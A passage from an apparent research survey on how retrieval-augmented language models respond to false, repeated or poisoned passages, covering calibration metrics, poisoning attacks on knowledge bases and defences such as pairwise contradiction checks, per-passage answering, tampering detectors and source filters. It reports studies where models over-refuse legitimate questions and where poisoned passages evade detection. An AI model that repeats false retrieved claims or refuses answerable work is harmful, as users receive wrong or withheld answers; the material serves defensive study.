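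A model may also fail to use a memory that is correct. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about famous people and places. The model got 83.7% right from memory, with no passages. When given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from the context, it refused every time. Retrieval systems often include such an instruction, which can stop a model from using the knowledge that would expose a false passage.

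### When most passages support the false version

Models tend to favour repeated claims, so several copies of a false passage can make it look like the consensus. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models favoured the repeated claim even when both copies came from the same social media source and a government source contradicted it.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether copies also affect models that act as judges. The models read news reports containing false claims about invented people, and answered "true", "false" or "unsure". With one report, Phi-4 accepted 33% of the false claims and was unsure about the rest. With three identical copies, it accepted 96%. Gemini Pro accepted 11% with one report, 59% with three identical copies, and 100% when the three reports had different wording.

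When a note explained that all the copies came from one source, Gemini Pro answered "unsure" every time. This is the right answer, because a model can't know whether a report about an invented person is true. But the note didn't help it identify the false reports. In a version with only "true" and "false" as options, the judges accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates.

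Checking whether different documents agree has the same weakness. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rejects influential claims with little support from other documents. When false documents supported each other, they got past this check 70.3% of the time.

### Three kinds of self-assessment

Even when a true version is available, researchers need some way to read the model's judgement. They have used three:

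- **A verdict on the passages.** The model reports that the passages conflict, or that one of them looks false.
- **A stated confidence in the answer.** The model answers "1,284" and adds that it is 90% sure. Some studies grade how assertive the wording is instead.
- **A computed confidence.** Software calculates how sure the model is from the probabilities it gives to the tokens in its answer, or from how much its answers vary when it repeats the task.

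Only the model's verdict is directly about the passages. Its confidence applies to its answer and can be high simply because the passages support that answer well. If four corrupted passages give Tarnholt's headcount as 1,284, high confidence in that figure is reasonable, but the figure is still wrong.

A common measure of whether confidence is justified is expected calibration error. Researchers sort *N* answers into groups with similar confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

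calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × | share right − average confidence |

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the error is 30 percentage points.

### Verdicts on the passages

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, a paper from August, tested verdicts on questions that require facts from several documents. A clean context had five Wikipedia documents. In a poisoned context, false documents had replaced two of the five. Four open models had to distinguish the two kinds without any training for the task. The scores are AUROC on three sets of questions, where 0.5 is guessing:

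| Model | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts were useful, while those of Llama and Qwen3-30B were close to worthless. The paper also reports F1 scores. If the models gave plain yes-or-no verdicts, the two scores together determine recall and false-alarm rates. On 2Wiki, Qwen2.5-7B would have flagged about 84% of the poisoned contexts and 13% of the clean ones. Llama would have flagged nearly all the poisoned contexts, but also more than 90% of the clean ones.

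Ren and colleagues suggest that the larger models did worse because their training made them accept the context too readily. The calculated rates don't fit this explanation for Qwen3-30B, whose problem seems to have been that it flagged too many clean contexts. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 85% of them on all three sets.

A model's judgement of a passage also has to affect its answer. Yu and colleagues measured how often DeepSeek-Chat endorsed a false claim on 100 questions with poisoned passages. It did so 34% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 24% of the time when told to check for contradictions and ignore suspicious information. They report that the model noticed contradictions in its reasoning and still endorsed false claims. Models in other studies similarly mentioned a tool's error in their reasoning and then repeated it to the user.

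Separating the verdict from the answer worked better, reducing endorsement to 10%. One call classified the passages as dangerous or safe, and a second answered from the passages if they were safe or from the model's own knowledge if they were not. But if the model discards the passages for a question about Tarnholt, it has no knowledge of its own to answer from.

The instruction to check for contradictions also made the model much more cautious. It answered "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions, even when correct passages were available. It also endorsed false claims on 24% of them, so some answers probably did both.

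### Stated confidence

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models to answer questions from three retrieved passages and give their confidence as a percentage. The average calibration error was more than 40 points. The passages were ordinary search results, so false passages were not the main cause of the error.

The researchers gave two of the models a correct passage, either alone or with two others that supported a wrong answer. Adding the contradictory passages left stated confidence about the same but made it worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC fell by 9.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and by 16.1% for a small DeepSeek model. Irrelevant passages lowered AUROC almost as much, and they made the models more confident. A drop in confidence would therefore be an unreliable sign of false passages, since contradiction didn't reliably lower the models'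 confidence.

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, June 2026) used questions about common misconceptions. Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. Yigit-Sert prompted the model to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table covers only questions that the model had answered correctly without passages.

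| False passages | Wrong answers, GPT-4o | Wrong answers, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One of three | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two of three | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| All three | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Most of the errors didn't depend on false passages. GPT-4o answered 28 of its 74 questions wrongly when all the passages were clean, 31 when one of three was false, and 42 when all were false.

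Yigit-Sert graded the wording of each answer as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2) instead of having the models rate their own confidence. For both models, wrong answers scored about 1.6 points higher when all the passages were false than when they were clean. Because the scale ends at 2, wrong answers based on clean passages averaged at most about 0.4, so most of them were hedged.

One possible reason is that the two kinds of error were different. A model that can't find the answer in clean passages may hedge, while a model that repeats a false passage has a definite answer. If so, the results would show that readers can't rely on assertive wording to rule out a false passage, but not that false passages make a model more confident in the same mistake. The sample was also small, and one person assigned the grades.

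### When the most confident answers are usually wrong

Wrong answers about building safety can be dangerous, so it matters how confidently a model gives them. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), a master's thesis, tested a system that answers questions about UK building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. When the system's document collection contained false passages, strict accuracy on answered questions fell by 21.6 points, from 89.6% to 68.0%. The share of strongly asserted answers fell by only 4.3 points, which could be due to chance.

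In a later test with different false passages, the model also rated its confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Of the 150 questions, 75 were targets, meaning the collection contained false passages about them.

| | Clean collection | Poisoned collection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated 5 | 95% | 75% |
| Share of those that were correct | 91.4% | 61.6% |
| AUROC of the ratings | 0.650 | 0.489 |

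The model gave fewer top ratings when the collection was poisoned, so its ratings did respond to the false passages. But they no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and on the 75 targeted questions they were worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.188. This means a randomly chosen right answer to these questions would be rated higher than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 19% of the time, counting ties as half. Of the 134 answers that the model rated 5, about 16 were correct.

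Ratings can fall below chance if they reflect how well the passages support an answer, because false passages clearly support a wrong answer that repeats them and contradict the right one. A separate NLI program in the same system, which checked whether the cited text supported each answer, showed this pattern. Its average confidence was 0.74 for wrong answers that cited false passages and 0.64 for correct answers. The false passages did support those wrong answers, so high confidence from the program doesn't show that an answer is true.

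Trusting the lower-rated answer would raise the AUROC from 0.188 to 0.812, but this works only for someone who already knows which questions have false passages. On the clean collection, correct answers tended to get higher ratings, so reversing the ratings there would favour wrong answers.

The share of correct answers that mentioned conflicting sources rose from zero to 9.4%, a small sign that the model sometimes noticed the conflict.

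These results all come from one system and one commercial DeepSeek model, and another model might rate itself quite differently. Repeated answers to the same 75 questions are not independent, and He describes the 0.188 as "descriptive only". That figure is good evidence that ratings can point the wrong way, but it doesn't estimate how often they do.

### Confidence computed from probabilities and repeated answers

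Token probabilities might reveal a model's uncertainty even when its answer doesn't state it. At each step of an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it were uncertain which of the two headcounts was correct, neither should get a very high probability, and repeated answers should vary.

Ren and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B was more confident when its context was poisoned. The average probability of the answer's tokens was higher than in clean contexts, and it varied less between answers. When the model answered each question ten times, its answers were also more alike. A filter that flagged low-confidence or inconsistent answers would therefore tend to pass the poisoned cases.

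The model's attention partly explains this. The model spread its attention fairly evenly across clean documents, but in poisoned contexts it concentrated on the false documents, which the paper calls attention collapse. A simple classifier trained on attention patterns detected poisoned contexts with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93, even though the model's own confidence was misleading. But the classifier needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

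The high confidence may come partly from how directly the false documents answer the question. The questions need facts from several documents, so a model with clean documents has to combine them, while a false document may state an answer outright. A true document that stated the answer as plainly might produce equally high confidence and concentrated attention. Comparing such documents with the false ones would show whether these signals are related to falsehood.

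Semantic entropy is a more refined measure of repeated answers. Software groups the answers by meaning and calculates

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. If a model gives Tarnholt's headcount as 1,284 five times and 1,248 five times, the entropy is 0.69. With eight answers of 1,284 and two of 1,248, it is 0.50. With ten answers of 1,284 it is zero, whether or not the number is true.

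*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions about common misconceptions. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average, but the AUROC was only 0.58 because models repeat popular errors confidently. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combined semantic entropy with token probabilities and still had difficulty identifying errors that a model repeats confidently. False passages seem to produce the same kind of error.

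Even training a model to give accurate probabilities may not prevent the problem. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested four decision models, which choose an action and give its probability without writing out any reasoning. Each of 1,440 tasks showed a web page with numbers and asked the model to click the right answer. The average calibration error was 2.6% on clean pages and about 36% when a comment on the page contained a false claim.

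False claims about the answer cut the accuracy of a model called Jev 1.13 from 94.8% to 36.8%, but its average confidence fell only from 93.0% to 83.4%. On the tasks it got right with the clean page but wrong with the false claims, it was at least 80% confident in three quarters of its answers, so a filter that accepted answers at or above 80% confidence would have let those errors through.

This failure was avoidable, because the original numbers were on the same page as the false claim. Not every model failed this way. When a comment gave a false meaning for the numbers, OpenAI's Luna Decisions was 45.0% accurate, but its confidence fell to 54.8%, which would have been a reasonable warning.

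### A refusal is not a warning

A system can't reliably treat a refusal to answer as a sign that something is wrong with the passages. In Fasolino's September study, software altered names, numbers or statements in up to three retrieved passages, and Llama 3.1 8B then answered from them.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers containing a false value | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
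| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The second column counts questions that the model answered correctly with the original passages but not with the altered ones. The model refused to answer many of these, so the 72% is not the share of users who would receive a false answer.

The model refused more often as more passages were false, but the controls show that refusals have other causes. It refused every question when the passages were true but irrelevant, so a refusal may only mean that the search failed to find relevant passages. The refusal rate also depends on the questions, which differ between rows. In the first row, where the software had tried to alter a passage but found nothing to change, the model refused 31.3% of the time. It refused only 12.2% of the time in a separate test with clean passages for all the questions.

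A refusal doesn't show that the model rejected the false information either. In 57.6% of the responses that contained a false value, the model also declined to commit to an answer. A user might read a false headcount, then a remark that the context is insufficient, and still remember the headcount.

Fasolino replaced an earlier version of the study because a programming error had put an altered passage in every supposedly clean context. The new version includes a check that its clean prompts are identical, but it still covers only one small model and 37 different questions.

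### Where the model's own judgement helped

Reasoning before answering can improve a model's resistance to false claims. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues compared Luna Decisions with GPT-6 Luna, which has the same underlying model but can reason. They instructed both to weigh outside claims against the original numbers. On the tasks with false claims, Luna Decisions answered 38.5% correctly, and GPT-6 Luna answered 95.8% correctly after fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning on average. With reasoning, the average response time rose from 0.29 to 1.94 seconds.

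Reasoning accounts for only about a third of that improvement. The false claims determined 51.0% of Luna Decisions' choices, 19.8% of GPT-6 Luna's with reasoning switched off, and 4.2% with a little reasoning. The rest of the improvement therefore came from another difference between the two versions. The test used only 48 tasks, all of them calculations that the model could check against the page.

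Training can make stated confidence more accurate. Liu and colleagues used about 2,000 examples to train models to judge the passages before answering. This reduced calibration error by 10.9% on questions like those used in training and by 8.0% on others. Under the training rules, a model given conflicting passages should give the same answer and confidence as it would have without them. For Tarnholt, that would be an unsure guess, even though the model could have reported both headcounts.

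A model's answers can also reveal which passage it depends on. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a filter that has the model answer once with all the documents and again with each one removed, then compares the answers. According to He's summary, the filter was enough to stop the attacks in the paper's tests. But this method measures a passage's influence, and true passages can be influential too. If only one passage gives Tarnholt's headcount, removing it will change the answer whether or not the number is right. The filter can also miss a false headcount that three passages repeat, because removing any one of them may not change the answer.

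### What a verdict is worth

As with contradictions, the rarer corruption is, the fewer warnings are right. Suppose that 1% of inputs contain a corrupted passage, and a model flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Corrupted | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or about 14%. In general, if *p* is the share of corrupted inputs, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate,

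precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A flag still raises the chance of corruption from 1% to 14%, which may justify checking the source. It is a poor reason to discard the passages or withhold the answer, as the contradiction gate does, because six out of seven flagged inputs would be clean. If 10% of inputs were corrupted rather than 1%, 64% of flags would be right.

Lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision more than raising recall does. If 1% of inputs are corrupted and the false-alarm rate is 5%, even perfect recall would raise precision to only about 17%. At 80% recall, cutting the false-alarm rate to about 0.8% would make half the flags correct.

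Based on the rates calculated for Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the four models in Ren and colleagues' test, its flags have a precision of about 6% on 2Wiki and 16% on MuSiQue. Llama 3.1 8B's precision on 2Wiki is 1.1%, so a flag from it would give the user almost no new information.

A detector that relies on contradictions does worse when the true version is missing. Suppose only half of the corrupted inputs also contain a true version, and the model finds 80% of the contradictions in those. Its recall for corruption is then 40%, and with the same 5% false-alarm rate, its precision falls to about 7%.

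If recall is high, the absence of a flag can also be useful evidence that an input is clean. In the table, 20 of the 9,425 unflagged inputs are corrupted, or 0.2%, compared with 1% of all inputs. But models give far fewer warnings when nobody has asked them to check, as the study of altered tools showed. If a model flagged 4% of corrupted inputs and no clean ones, 96 of the 9,996 unflagged inputs would be corrupted. The chance of corruption would fall only from 1% to 0.96%, so the user could infer almost nothing from the absence of a warning.

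## Which checks catch what the model misses, and at what cost?

A system can guard against contradictions, such as Tarnholt's two headcounts, without relying on the model to mention them. Software can compare the passages before the model answers, check the answer afterwards, or restrict which documents the search returns. Some of these checks use a language model but give it a narrower task, as the contradiction gate and *ConflictScore*'s claim-by-claim method do.

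| Check | What it needs | What it can catch | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the characters | Two near-identical passages | Any changed character | Flags harmless edits and is little use for reworded text |
| Extract and compare values | Both values in the retrieved text | Conflicting numbers, however close | About one model call per passage, and false alarms when software matches the wrong facts |
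| Check every pair of passages | Two passages about the same fact | Conflicts of any kind | Comparisons and false alarms grow quickly with the number of passages |
| Answer from each passage separately | Several passages that each contain the answer | A false value that most passages contradict | One call per passage, and more refusals |
| Look for signs of tampering | The retrieved text | Inserted instructions and crude additions | Slow, and misses clean edits |
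| Filter by source | A list of approved documents | Documents that aren't on the list | Somebody has to maintain the list, and the filter can exclude legitimate documents |
| Check the answer against its citations | An answer with citations | Claims that the cited text doesn't support | Can refuse many good answers, and passes false claims that false passages support |

### Comparing the numbers as numbers

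Once software has both headcounts, a small gap is no harder to detect than a large one. The difficulty is in getting the right two numbers side by side. A procedure for this could have five steps:

1. Align the passages. A text-comparison tool can line up the sentences of near-identical passages. For reworded ones, software can search for sentences about the same subject.
2. Extract the facts. A model fills in a row for each number, with the entity, attribute, date, value and unit, plus any limit on what the number covers, such as "excluding agency staff". It also copies the sentence that the number came from.
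3. Normalise the rows. Software removes commas from numbers, converts units and puts dates in one format.
4. Compare the values. If two rows match on everything except the value, software checks whether the values differ by more than a stated tolerance.
5. Refer each mismatch, with both sentences, to a model or a person.

The closest published system is *DataRecycle* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which builds tables from numbers scattered across the web. It bases the tolerance on how precisely a source states each number. Unless the source gives its own margin of error, the range extends half a unit of the last significant digit either side of the number, so 3.78 becomes 3.775 to 3.785. Two values are compatible if their ranges overlap.

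The factory paragraphs produce these rows:

| Field | First paragraph | Second paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Tarnholt factory | Tarnholt factory |
| Attribute | Number of employees | Number of employees |
| Date | 2024 | 2024 |
| Value | 1284 | 1248 |
| Unit | People | People |
| Range | 1,283.5 to 1,284.5 | 1,247.5 to 1,248.5 |

The ranges don't overlap, so the software reports a mismatch of 36 people. If a third passage gave the headcount as "about 1,300", its range would be 1,250 to 1,350, which includes 1,284 but not 1,248.

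The ranges for 1,284 and 1,283 meet at 1,283.5. If the rule counted that as an overlap, it would miss every pair of whole numbers that differ by one, a common kind of error in the Wikipedia facts that Semnani and colleagues checked. Zeros at the end of a number are ambiguous, since 1,280 may be an exact count or a figure rounded to the nearest ten.

A percentage tolerance is simpler but riskier. *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search the web, uses one for large measurements. It also removes commas and units before comparing numbers, so that "12,742 km" matches an expected answer of "12742". A small tolerance makes sense for the diameter of a planet, but a tolerance of 3% would treat the two Tarnholt headcounts as equal.

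### When software compares the wrong facts

In *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking*, Pang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied Chinese financial documents, where the same figure often appears in several tables. They concentrate on alignment, which is deciding which numbers represent the same fact, and use simple rules to compare the values. An auditor's report in their collection has 8,825 numbers on average, or about 39 million possible pairs.

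Pang and colleagues' system, CoFiTCheck, uses a small model to discard unlikely pairs of figures and a second model to judge the rest. The second model sees the surrounding tables with the numbers hidden. If it saw the numbers, it could match figures because they were equal and miss the unequal pairs that the system needs to find. With the larger version of the second model, a document takes about 41 seconds on four graphics cards. They estimate that judging every pair without the first stage would take almost 13 days.

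The best version had an F1 of 87% on auditor's reports and 90% to 92% on the other two types of document. An auditor's report contains about 1,130 true pairs on average, so at the published precision and recall, the system would also match about 140 pairs wrongly. Most of these would probably contain different numbers and cause false alarms. Even so, Pang and colleagues report that AutoCheck, an earlier and less accurate system, reduced auditing hours by 52% to 68%.

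General-purpose models were worse at judging pairs. OpenAI's o1 had an F1 of 77%, while a model with half a billion parameters reached 87% after training on the task. All these scores measure how well the models match facts, so they don't show how many wrong figures the system would catch.

The Tarnholt paragraphs are easy to align because their wording is nearly identical. If the second passage instead described "the compressor plant" and its "workforce of 1,248", software that didn't recognise the plant as the Tarnholt factory would never compare the headcounts, and the user would get no warning. If there were two factories called Tarnholt, software could mistake them for one and report a conflict between two correct numbers.

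*Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) compares answers by meaning, which reduces one source of false alarms. It treats "George II" and "George II of Great Britain" as the same person, but marks elevations of 22 m and 10 m for Dakar as a possible inconsistency. Both elevations could be right, since a city's elevation depends on where it is measured. A further step sorts such cases into categories.

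The extraction step adds errors. In tests of DataRecycle, Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 99% of values and 95.5% of units correctly, while GPT-4o-mini extracted 92.5% of values and 92% of units correctly. If the errors are independent, 2% of pairs would contain at least one wrong value with Claude, and 14% would with GPT-4o-mini. Most such errors would create a conflict where none exists, but some could hide a real one. For example, if the model copied 1,284 into both rows for Tarnholt, the conflict would disappear. Software can guard against this by checking that each extracted number appears in the sentence the model quoted for it.

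### Telling a correction from a contradiction

Suppose Tarnholt's owner corrected 1,284 to 1,248 but the old page stayed online. The two rows would match on everything except the value. The procedure would correctly report a mismatch, but it couldn't identify one figure as a replacement for the other, because the rows contain the date of the count but not the date of publication.

DataRecycle has a model sort mismatches into four causes, each with its own response. It discards values for the wrong entity and extracts misread values again. If the attribute is ambiguous, it asks the user which meaning they want. If the sources really do disagree, it keeps both values and shows them with their sources. The last response would be right for Tarnholt.

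*Contract2Plan* (2026) describes a system for planning purchases from contracts that also tries to choose between conflicting versions. Newer terms replace older ones, and a signed addendum outranks the main agreement, which outranks an email. If the order is still unclear, the system uses a cautious value, where it can prove that this is safe under the contract, or asks for confirmation.

Rules like these are only as reliable as the dates and document types they use. In He's study of building regulations, three false passages were made to look like amendments from 2026. One changed the minimum width of an escape stair from 800 mm to 900 mm. All 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as current. A rule that favoured the newest document would also have selected the false value if it took the date from the passage. It should take the date from a record that the passage's author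 can't edit.

No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure on near-identical passages that differ in one number. Liu and colleagues tested extraction, the checking of individual records and how people used DataRecycle, but they did not measure how many contradictions the complete system finds or how many false alarms it raises.

### How false alarms grow with the number of pairs

Another approach is to judge every pair of passages for conflict. With *n* passages there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten passages make 45. If the check wrongly flags a share *f* of clean pairs, and errors on different pairs are independent, the share of clean sets with at least one false alarm is

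1 − (1 − *f*)^(*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

| Passages | Pairs | Clean sets flagged if *f* = 0.1% | Clean sets flagged if *f* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1% | 18% |
| 10 | 45 | 4% | 60% |
| 20 | 190 | 17% | 98% |

Ten passages form 45 pairs, so a false-alarm rate of 2% per pair would produce an average of 0.9 false alarms in each set that contains no conflict. If the errors were independent, most of these sets would be flagged. Real errors are probably not independent, because one oddly worded passage could cause several false alarms in the same set. The average would then be the same, but more sets would go unflagged.

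Extracting values scales better than having a model compare every pair of passages, because the model reads each passage once and ordinary software compares the values. Ten passages need about ten model calls instead of 45.

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks pairs of retrieved passages for contradictions in two stages, which reduces the number of language model calls. It retrieves five passages per question, which makes ten pairs. A small classifier first classifies each pair using the passages' embeddings, and only low-confidence pairs go to a language model. The classifier handles 73% of pairs without the language model.

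| Method | Accuracy on pairs | Cost per question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model for every pair | 95.1% | $0.068 | 2.34 seconds |
| Classifier alone | 89.2% | no model calls | 0.12 seconds |
| Both stages | 90.8% | $0.026 | 0.85 seconds |

The two-stage version costs 62% less than using the language model for everything, but it makes nearly twice as many errors. Its precision is 92.1% and its recall is 85.6%. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it wrongly flags about 5.4% of pairs that don't contradict each other. If errors were independent, checking every pair would wrongly flag 43% of contradiction-free sets of five passages and 92% of such sets of ten.

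The team built the test set for these results by having GPT-4o insert conflicts into answers to real questions. People checked 100 items and found that 91% of the insertions had worked as intended. Without retraining, the detector's F1 fell from 88.7% to 83.4% on naturally ambiguous questions.

Wang and colleagues didn't test small numerical changes, and the first stage, which uses an embedding model called MiniLM, may be poorly suited to them. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, plotted MiniLM's embeddings of paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences, and found that all three overlapped in one large cluster. A simple trained layer could still separate them, but those contradictions were negated statements, which change the meaning of a sentence far more than swapping two digits does. If the classifier were confident that the Tarnholt paragraphs agreed,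 it would never send them to the language model.

When ConflictRAG finds a conflict, it adds a note to the answer. Removing these notes reduced correct answers by only 1.3 points, but the transparency score fell from 4.35 to 1.42 out of 5. An evaluation that measured only correct answers would have shown almost no benefit from the notes.

### Answering from each passage separately

A system can also avoid giving the model conflicting passages together. RobustRAG has the model answer from one passage at a time, then combines the answers. For Tarnholt, one call would return 1,284 and another 1,248. Software can then detect the conflict by comparing the answers, so the model doesn't have to.

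*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested the RobustRAG defense on 100 questions for each type of attack, with five retrieved passages per question. In one attack, false passages supported an answer chosen by the attacker. RobustRAG cut that attack's success rate from 62% to 31% and raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 43%. It cut the success rate of a stronger attack from 88% to 26%.

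One attack in the benchmark failed even without a defence, which gives an idea of how much accuracy RobustRAG loses when nothing is wrong. The ordinary system answered 99% of those questions correctly, while RobustRAG answered 84% correctly and refused 14%. Each RobustRAG call sees only one passage, which may not contain enough information to answer the question. For example, no single call could subtract the number of deaths in one passage from the number of people aboard in another.

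The method needs at least one model call per passage. If several pages repeat a false number, that number can still be the most common answer. In a case like Tarnholt, showing the user the separate answers would be better than combining them.

Without using any special method, Zhang and colleagues cut the first attack's success rate to 3% by adding many passages with the right answer to the collection. That helps with well-documented facts, but a fact like a small factory's headcount may appear on only one or two pages.

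### Looking for signs of tampering

Researchers at Tampere University in Finland built a check that needs neither a trusted copy nor a list of approved sources. The evaluation agent that Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, describe uses an NLI program to measure how well the retrieved documents support the answer. It also looks for five signs of poisoning:

- phrases that override instructions or announce a contradiction
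- odd formatting, such as long stretches of capitals
- disagreement between the two halves of a document
- disagreement between documents
- a document whose embedding is far from the others

The agent combines the results into a trust index:

*T* = 0.4*F* + 0.35*C* + 0.25(1 − *P*)

Here *F* is the documents' support for the answer, *C* is the agreement between documents, and *P* is the poison score. All three range from 0 to 1. If *P* is above 0.70, the agent reduces *T* by up to 40%. A result below 0.5 counts as untrustworthy.

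Each run had 100 samples, of which about 15 were poisoned:

| Change to the document | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted instruction | 100% | 93.8% |
| Appended contradiction | 53.3% | 88.9% |
| Subtle edit, such as a false qualifier | 20% | 100% |
| Name or number swapped in place | 0% | no flags |

The recall figures are imprecise because there were so few poisoned samples. The 95% confidence interval for swaps runs from 0% to 20%. Average recall for swaps in two repeat runs was 3.3%, or one detection in about 30.

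Swaps got through because documents with swaps had an average *P* of only 0.32, compared with about 0.99 for documents with inserted instructions. If *F* and *C* were both 0.9, the index would be 0.42 for a document with an inserted instruction and 0.85 for one with a swap.

A swapped number gives the signals almost nothing to detect. Changing 1,248 to 1,284 adds no suspicious phrase or odd formatting, the two halves of the document still agree, and the document's embedding hardly changes. The NLI program doesn't help because an answer of "1,284" matches the altered document. The researchers also replaced the original document with the altered one, so the search couldn't return a true version for comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent would miss a conflict between two Tarnholt pages if it received both.

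In a second test, Giri and colleagues applied the agent to 40 rules for writing secure software, where changing a value could make one rule inconsistent with others. Recall for swaps rose to 58%, but precision was only 29%. The published figures imply that the agent caught 7 of 12 altered samples and wrongly flagged 17 of 68 clean ones. It caught none of the appended contradictions.

The check added 14.7 seconds per question on an ordinary processor. Its results also depended on the model's writing style. Qwen 3.5 tended to hedge its answers, which lowered the NLI scores, and the agent wrongly flagged about a quarter of its clean samples.

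### Trusting the source instead of the text

A system can check where a document came from without judging its content. In a study by He, a source filter compared each document with a list of official ones. The list also contained a hash of each document, a short code that changes if anybody edits the text. The study tested the filter together with two other checks. One compared facts with 145 stored values from the official rules, and the other used a natural language inference (NLI) program to compare each sentence of the answer with the text it cited.

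An attack counted as successful if the answer contained the attacker's value, omitted the true one and wasn't a refusal. The table shows five of the eight combinations that He tested:

| Checks | Attack succeeded | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions correct | Other questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Source filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.7% | 92.3% |
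| Stored values | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| NLI check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Source filter and NLI check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The source filter was clearly the best single check. It caused no measurable loss of accuracy in a separate test on a clean collection, although the margin of error allowed for a loss of up to 4.6 points. With a different setting for searching the system's graph of facts, the filter reduced accuracy by 32 points, so the finding of no measurable loss applies only to the main configuration.

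The NLI check mostly stopped attacks by refusing to answer. The four combinations that included it refused 69% to 80% of attacked questions. In the main experiment, the NLI program never returned "contradiction". Every refusal followed a "neutral" verdict, meaning the program could not confirm the sentence from the cited text, so it rejected true answers along with false ones.

The stored values made no measurable difference, but this was a poor test of them. They covered only 74 of the 150 questions. The attack mostly made false claims about which rule applied, not about numbers, and the false passages still reached the model. A stored headcount of 1,248 could easily expose the error on a page that gives 1,284, if someone had recorded the correct figure and kept it up to date.

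A source filter misses different errors. It passes an error that was already in an official document when somebody added the document to the list. It should catch a later change to the document, because the hash would no longer match, but a legitimate correction changes the hash too. The tests covered only added documents, not altered ones.

He also tested a genuine amendment that wasn't on the list. The system answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was listed and 3 when it was absent. The filter caused no apparent loss of accuracy only because it leaked. It blocked the amendment's passages, but the same wording reached the model through descriptions in the graph of facts, as did poisoned text. A filter without the leak would have blocked the amendment completely.

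More checks don't necessarily make a system better. Adding the NLI check to the source filter reduced successful attacks from 2.3% to zero, but it also reduced correct answers to the attacked questions from 85.7% to 19.4%. The combination would look better than the source filter alone if we counted only successful attacks.
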